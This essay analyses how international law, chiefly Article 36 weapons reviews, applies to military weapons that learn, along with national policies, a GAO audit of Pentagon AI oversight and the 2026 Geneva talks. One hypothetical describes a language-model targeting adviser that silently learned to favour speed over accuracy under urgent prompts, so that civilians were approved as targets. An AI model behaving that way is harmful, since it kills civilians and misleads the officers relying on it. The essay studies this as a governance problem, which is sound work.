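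The legal standards for those judgements were written for people. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker had a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. A network has no beliefs, so a reviewer has to translate these standards into something measurable. One suggestion is that a weapon should do at least as well as a trained human operator. Suppose trained operators attack wrongly in one of every 200 decisions of a certain kind. By the rule of three, testers would need about 600 independent trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the weapon does no worse.

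The error rate also has to refer to a particular place. The imaginary weapon that learned to attack radar emitters errs in 2% of its training scenes and in 40% of scenes at the harbour. Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that many lawyers think a review need only assess the normal use expected of a weapon at the time of the review. On that reading, a reviewer could lawfully approve the emitter weapon for a region like the one in its training data. The approval would not cover the harbour, but the reviewer could define that limit only by geography, because nobody would know yet that radar was the problem.

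### A review that covers what the weapon may learn

A weapon that keeps learning in use may no longer be the one the reviewer examined. Read literally, Article 36 would require reviewers to anticipate, before deployment, everything the weapon might learn in combat. That is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems, so many commentators favour further reviews after deployment. Several states and the ICRC already treat a modified weapon as a new one, and in principle it matters little whether an engineer or the weapon's own learning changed it.

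But repeated reviews can come too late. If reviewers examine a weapon monthly and find in June that it began attacking ambulances in May, it has operated for weeks under a rule that nobody approved, which Article 36 is supposed to prevent.

One proposal in the legal literature solves the problem by requiring each review, including the first, to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. If reviewers can be sufficiently certain that the weapon will stay within that range, it never acts on an unreviewed rule, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36.

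The condition extends the proof problem that verifiers face. Let θₖ be the weapon's parameters at review k, and let R(θₖ) be the set of all parameters that learning might reach before review k + 1. X is again the set of inputs, and ψ is now a property that the law requires of the output. The reviewer needs to establish that

for all θ in R(θₖ) and all x in X, ψ(f_θ(x)) holds.

If a weapon is frozen, R(θₖ) contains only θₖ, so the reviewer has one network to assess. The reviewer of a weapon that keeps learning has to assess every network it might become. The legal condition is less strict than the formula because it requires only sufficient certainty, which good test results might provide without a proof.

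### Applying the condition to "locate and shoot"

This proposal comes from the lawyers who hold that learning changes only a weapon's means. Their example is again the weapon that locates and shoots targets and learns to aim ahead of moving ones. They would allow such learning without a new review as long as it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour, for instance by leading the weapon to engage targets closer to civilians than the first review assumed.

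Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weapon holds fire if it detects a civilian within 100 metres of the target, and that it can adjust this distance from experience by at most 2 metres after each engagement. The reviewers conclude that its planned use would remain lawful down to 80 metres. Ten engagements could reduce the distance to 80 metres, so the weapon needs another review before an eleventh update. The review interval has to be set in updates rather than days, because an enemy could use up the whole margin in one morning by sending fifty decoys past the weapon.

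If engineers enforced the 100 metres with a separate runtime limit, the interval between reviews would matter only for the network that detects the civilians.

Even learning to aim better can affect civilians. Before it learns, the weapon tends to miss a moving lorry by hitting the road behind it. Once it learns to aim ahead, its misses land in front of the lorry, where there may be a queue at a checkpoint. The reviewers would have to consider this, even though the goal is the same and the weapon hits more often. The distinction between improving the means and changing the behaviour is therefore less useful than it seems for deciding when a new review is due, because checking whether the risk to civilians has increased means examining what the weapon has learned, which is most of what a review involves.

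The condition becomes much harder to meet when the recognizer itself learns, because reviewers can no longer list what might change. Limiting the size of each update doesn't help much. A simple recognizer might multiply each of a million inputs, all between 0 and 1, by its own weight and add up the results to get a score. If an update changes every weight by no more than a millionth, the score can still change by as much as 1, and a change of 0.5 could turn a confident "hold" into "attack". Kwik thinks lawyers often overstate this danger, because altering individual weights does not fundamentally change how a network behaves. He is right about individual weights, but training adjusts a great many at once, all in whatever direction improves the training objective.

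The reviewers would therefore need a guarantee that covers every version the recognizer could become, in every scene. Today's verifiers can barely handle one version of a large recognizer under small changes to one picture. Testing can't replace the guarantee because the versions to be tested don't exist yet.

A large force requires more reviews. If a hundred of the weapons in the example each engage ten targets a day and learn separately, the army has to complete a hundred reviews a day. Some researchers hope that weapons could report their own changes and request reviews. That would work for the distance to civilians, which is a number with a known meaning. A recognizer that has begun to respond to radar can report that its parameters have changed, but it can report that radar now matters only if somebody has programmed it to check for radar.

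The condition allows a weapon to learn a few measured quantities within set bounds, but at present it rules out recognizers that learn in combat. Retraining between missions can meet the condition if reviewers examine each frozen version before use.

### When the weapon stays the same and people learn something

A frozen weapon can meet the condition on review intervals and still behave unexpectedly. Kwik, writing for the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, deals mainly with this case. He imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on local clothing confuses the recognizer when seen from one angle. The army had tested the drones on typical clothing from the region, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar incidents.

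The fault was in the parameters from the beginning, so discovering it changes what people know about the drones without changing the drones themselves. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation". Most rules on repeat reviews apply when someone modifies a weapon, so they would not apply here.

In his second example, officers analyse targets with a decision-support system built on a language model. They are under pressure and write their requests in an urgent tone. Nobody, including the system's engineers, knows that the model has learned to favour speed over accuracy when it detects urgency. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many approved targets were civilians. Both examples are hypothetical, but the second would be a clear case of unanticipated value learning.

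Kwik proposes that states treat every legal approval as provisional, collect data on what happens after deployment and revise the approval when they learn something important. Reviewers might ban the drones in regions where people wear such patterns. He thinks they could reasonably withdraw approval of the targeting adviser altogether, because even if officers were told to write calmly, the model could still detect other moods, with unknown effects.

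A new review takes time, so Kwik also wants armies to pool reports from the field. Suppose mistakes are independent, drones normally attack a civilian by mistake once in 1,000 flights, and each platoon makes 100 flights a week. A platoon will see at least one such mistake about one week in ten, and its commander may reasonably think it was bad luck. But if ten platoons in a region each report one mistake in the same week, the army has ten mistakes when it should expect one. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million, so something is wrong with those drones, even if nobody yet knows that clothing is involved.

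The condition on review intervals prevents a weapon from changing faster than lawyers can review it, while Kwik's approach corrects approvals that were wrong when reviewers gave them. An army that retrains its weapons and also learns from their use would need both. The condition aims to prevent any unreviewed behaviour, whereas Kwik accepts that some faults will be discovered only after they have killed people, and tries to prevent further deaths.

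His approach depends on armies finding out whom they have killed. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, which found that American assessments after strikes are slow, often incomplete and mostly concerned with whether the strike achieved its military purpose. The emitter weapon would do well in an assessment that checked only whether the signal had stopped. Kwik also admits that his proposal goes beyond existing law. Article 36 mentions study, development, acquisition and adoption, and a duty to keep reviewing a weapon already in service is hard to derive from those words.

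### What national policies say about learning

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that testers show the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. A panel of senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the panel's review but not the separate legal review.

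Under the 2023 revision, which Kwik quotes, a weapon's earlier approval doesn't cover a variant whose algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Moving the emitter weapon to the harbour might therefore require a new senior review because the environment is different, even though the network is the same.

Two terms in the rule are open to argument. It is more sensible to count the learned rule as part of the "algorithms", but a retrained network runs the same code with different parameters, so someone could claim that its algorithms had not changed. Officials must also decide whether a change is substantial. An update that raises a recognizer's success with protected vehicles from 90% to 96% may look like a minor improvement, even if the weapon now attacks white aid lorries that it did not attack before. Testing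 rules might catch this, since a 2020 summary of American policy, also quoted by Kwik, says that any change to the system's "operating state" requires new testing. But Kwik points out that when software changes gradually, it is unclear exactly when that duty begins.

The British Ministry of Defence reviews weapons at key stages of procurement and again when there is "any change in a systems' use or capability", according to a 2016 document that Kwik cites. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies ethical principles that it published in 2022. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs. Another, on reliability, calls for regular review and testing, particularly as systems learn and evolve or move to new settings. This principle addresses learning more explicitly than a general rule on modifications does, but it doesn't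 specify how often to test or how far a system may change between tests.

Belgium has the rule closest to what Kwik recommends. The Belgian armed forces must resubmit a weapon for evaluation if relevant new information becomes available after a review. Kwik gives this as an example of a review prompted by new information during development, but the rule's literal wording would also cover the discovery that a fielded drone responds to clothing. A state with this rule would still have to find the fault first, but it could not then refuse a new review on the ground that the drone was unchanged.

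In 2021 NATO adopted principles of responsible use for AI, which are not legally binding. They include explainability, reliability and governability. Governability means that users must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Explainability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable", which does not settle the dispute over whether a heat map is enough.

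China is unusual in including learning in its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks lists five characteristics of these weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The fifth is "evolution", meaning that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". The 2018 paper used the list to define lethal autonomous weapons in general, but in 2022 China used it to describe "unacceptable" ones, which it distinguished from acceptable weapons that stay under human control.

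This description comes close to describing unanticipated learning, but it would cover very few weapons. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, adding an off switch would exclude it, however strangely it learns. The description also covers only devices that evolve through contact with their surroundings, which excludes a frozen weapon that learned in the laboratory to attack radar emitters. And it refers to new functions and capabilities, while the emitter weapon has the abilities its developers intended but uses them on the wrong targets.

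These texts require testing, understanding, human judgement or a way to switch the system off, but none requires developers to state which features a learned rule relies on. A developer could comply with most of them without discovering that the weapon had learned to rely on radar, if the tests included too few lone emitters to reveal it.

### What the American watchdog found

Outsiders can learn little from written policies about what happens inside a weapons programme, and they rarely get to see it for themselves. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI. The guidance began with ethical principles in 2020, and a 2021 memorandum set out six priorities, or "tenets". *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,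 report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ, summarises the tenets as mainly concerning oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies.

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

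KJZZ reports that the requirements "weren't" aligned with the tenets, which could mean that some were and others weren't. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the stronger finding that none of the requirements in those four cases matched. Under either reading, the officials were describing their projects' written requirements, not how the systems behaved.

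The survey is also too small to support general claims about the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of 378 reported AI projects in February 2026. Even if the ten had been a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%, and they were not chosen at random. They included automatic target recognition as well as systems with other uses, so the published figures don't establish that any of the four or the three was a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that most of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight and apply the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring.

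Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. A project that ignores them therefore doesn't necessarily break Directive 3000.09 or the law. But the answer about monitoring matters for Kwik's proposal, because if nobody records what a system does after deployment, reviewers won't get the information that should make them reconsider its approval.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division, the office that is supposed to help, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. The working council, where different parts of the department discuss such problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of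 the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks to national security of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a real trade-off if an enemy gains a decisive advantage during a delay. The argument is weaker for faults that also make a weapon less effective, such as wasting ammunition on weather stations. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that people should equate responsible AI with AI that works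 in operations. That holds for many faults, but not all. A drone that flies over houses because enemy radar cannot detect it there may be more effective in battle, and the only reason to object would be concern for the people in the houses.

According to the GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy also expands "responsible AI" to include using models free from suppliers' usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Removing those restrictions may help an army carry out a lawful mission, but it doesn't show what the model has learned.

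### Would a ban on unpredictable weapons help?

The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In 2021 it described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the ICRC links the difficulty of predicting and limiting these weapons' effects to the rules that protect civilians.

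The ICRC's definition refers to a weapon's effects, which can be predictable even when its decision rule is not. Suppose a navy activates a weapon for one hour in an area of open sea that no civilian vessel can reach in time. The weapon can do very little harm to civilians, even if nobody knows what features its recognizer uses. If the navy instead activated it in a harbour for a month, its effects would depend almost entirely on those features. A ban based on effects would therefore cover some uses of a weapon and not others, and limits on place and time could bring many learned weapons within the law.

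Much would depend on how "sufficiently" was read. A strict reading would in effect ban deep networks that pick targets from pictures, as the strictest explainability requirement would, while a reading that accepted a good average test score would permit the emitter weapon. Anyone who knows that this weapon attacks emitters can predict its effects at the harbour, but a state that had examined it less closely might think that it attacks military vehicles and be badly surprised. That state could sincerely claim beforehand that its weapon was predictable, unless the treaty also specified how thoroughly a state had to examine its weapon.

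The United States and Russia have argued for years against a binding treaty, partly because they maintain that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. That law prohibits attacks whose effects nobody can limit as it requires, so a weapon too unpredictable to direct at a lawful target is already unlawful. The United States has also argued that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties, for example by improving aim or by letting a weapon wait when a soldier in danger would shoot. A ban written before states understand the technology might prevent those improvements. The United States has instead promoted better national weapons reviews, and in 2015 it proposed a shared document on what a thorough review should include. Russia has also argued that states have no agreed definition of the weapons and that restrictions might hinder civilian work on robotics and AI.

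The first of these arguments is the strongest. Attacks on civilian objects are already illegal, so a treaty is not needed to outlaw the emitter weapon's attacks on weather stations. It also would not help reviewers find the fault. But the argument relies heavily on national reviews, which most states either do not conduct or keep secret, and each state sets its own standard. A treaty could require reviews of learned behaviour, set a minimum standard for them and oblige states to repeat them after updates. The United States already imposes much of this on itself by policy, but a government can revise a directive far more easily than a treaty.

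A treaty on learning in weapons would be hard to verify, whichever side is right about the law. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone what parameters it carries or whether it is still learning. With access to its computer, they could check that the parameters match an approved copy. States are very unlikely to allow this for weapons in use, and even with a match, inspectors would know that the weapon follows the approved rule without knowing what that rule is.

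### The decision in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible new instrument, but left open whether the instrument should be legally binding. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), written before the conference, presented the text as a possible basis for a future instrument.

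Many states supported a treaty. In October, 163 had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the conference begin formal talks on binding rules. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

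After five days of talks, the conference agreed early on Saturday 21 November on a mandate for two more years of work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts may also recommend a legal form for the instrument, such as a binding protocol.

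A News quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as calling this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the parties have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, but any of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

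Until 2028 at the earliest, the rules for a weapon that learns will come from Article 36, the general law of war and each state's own policy. A state that retrains its drones every few days must decide for itself which updates need a new legal review, and other states may never find out what it decided.
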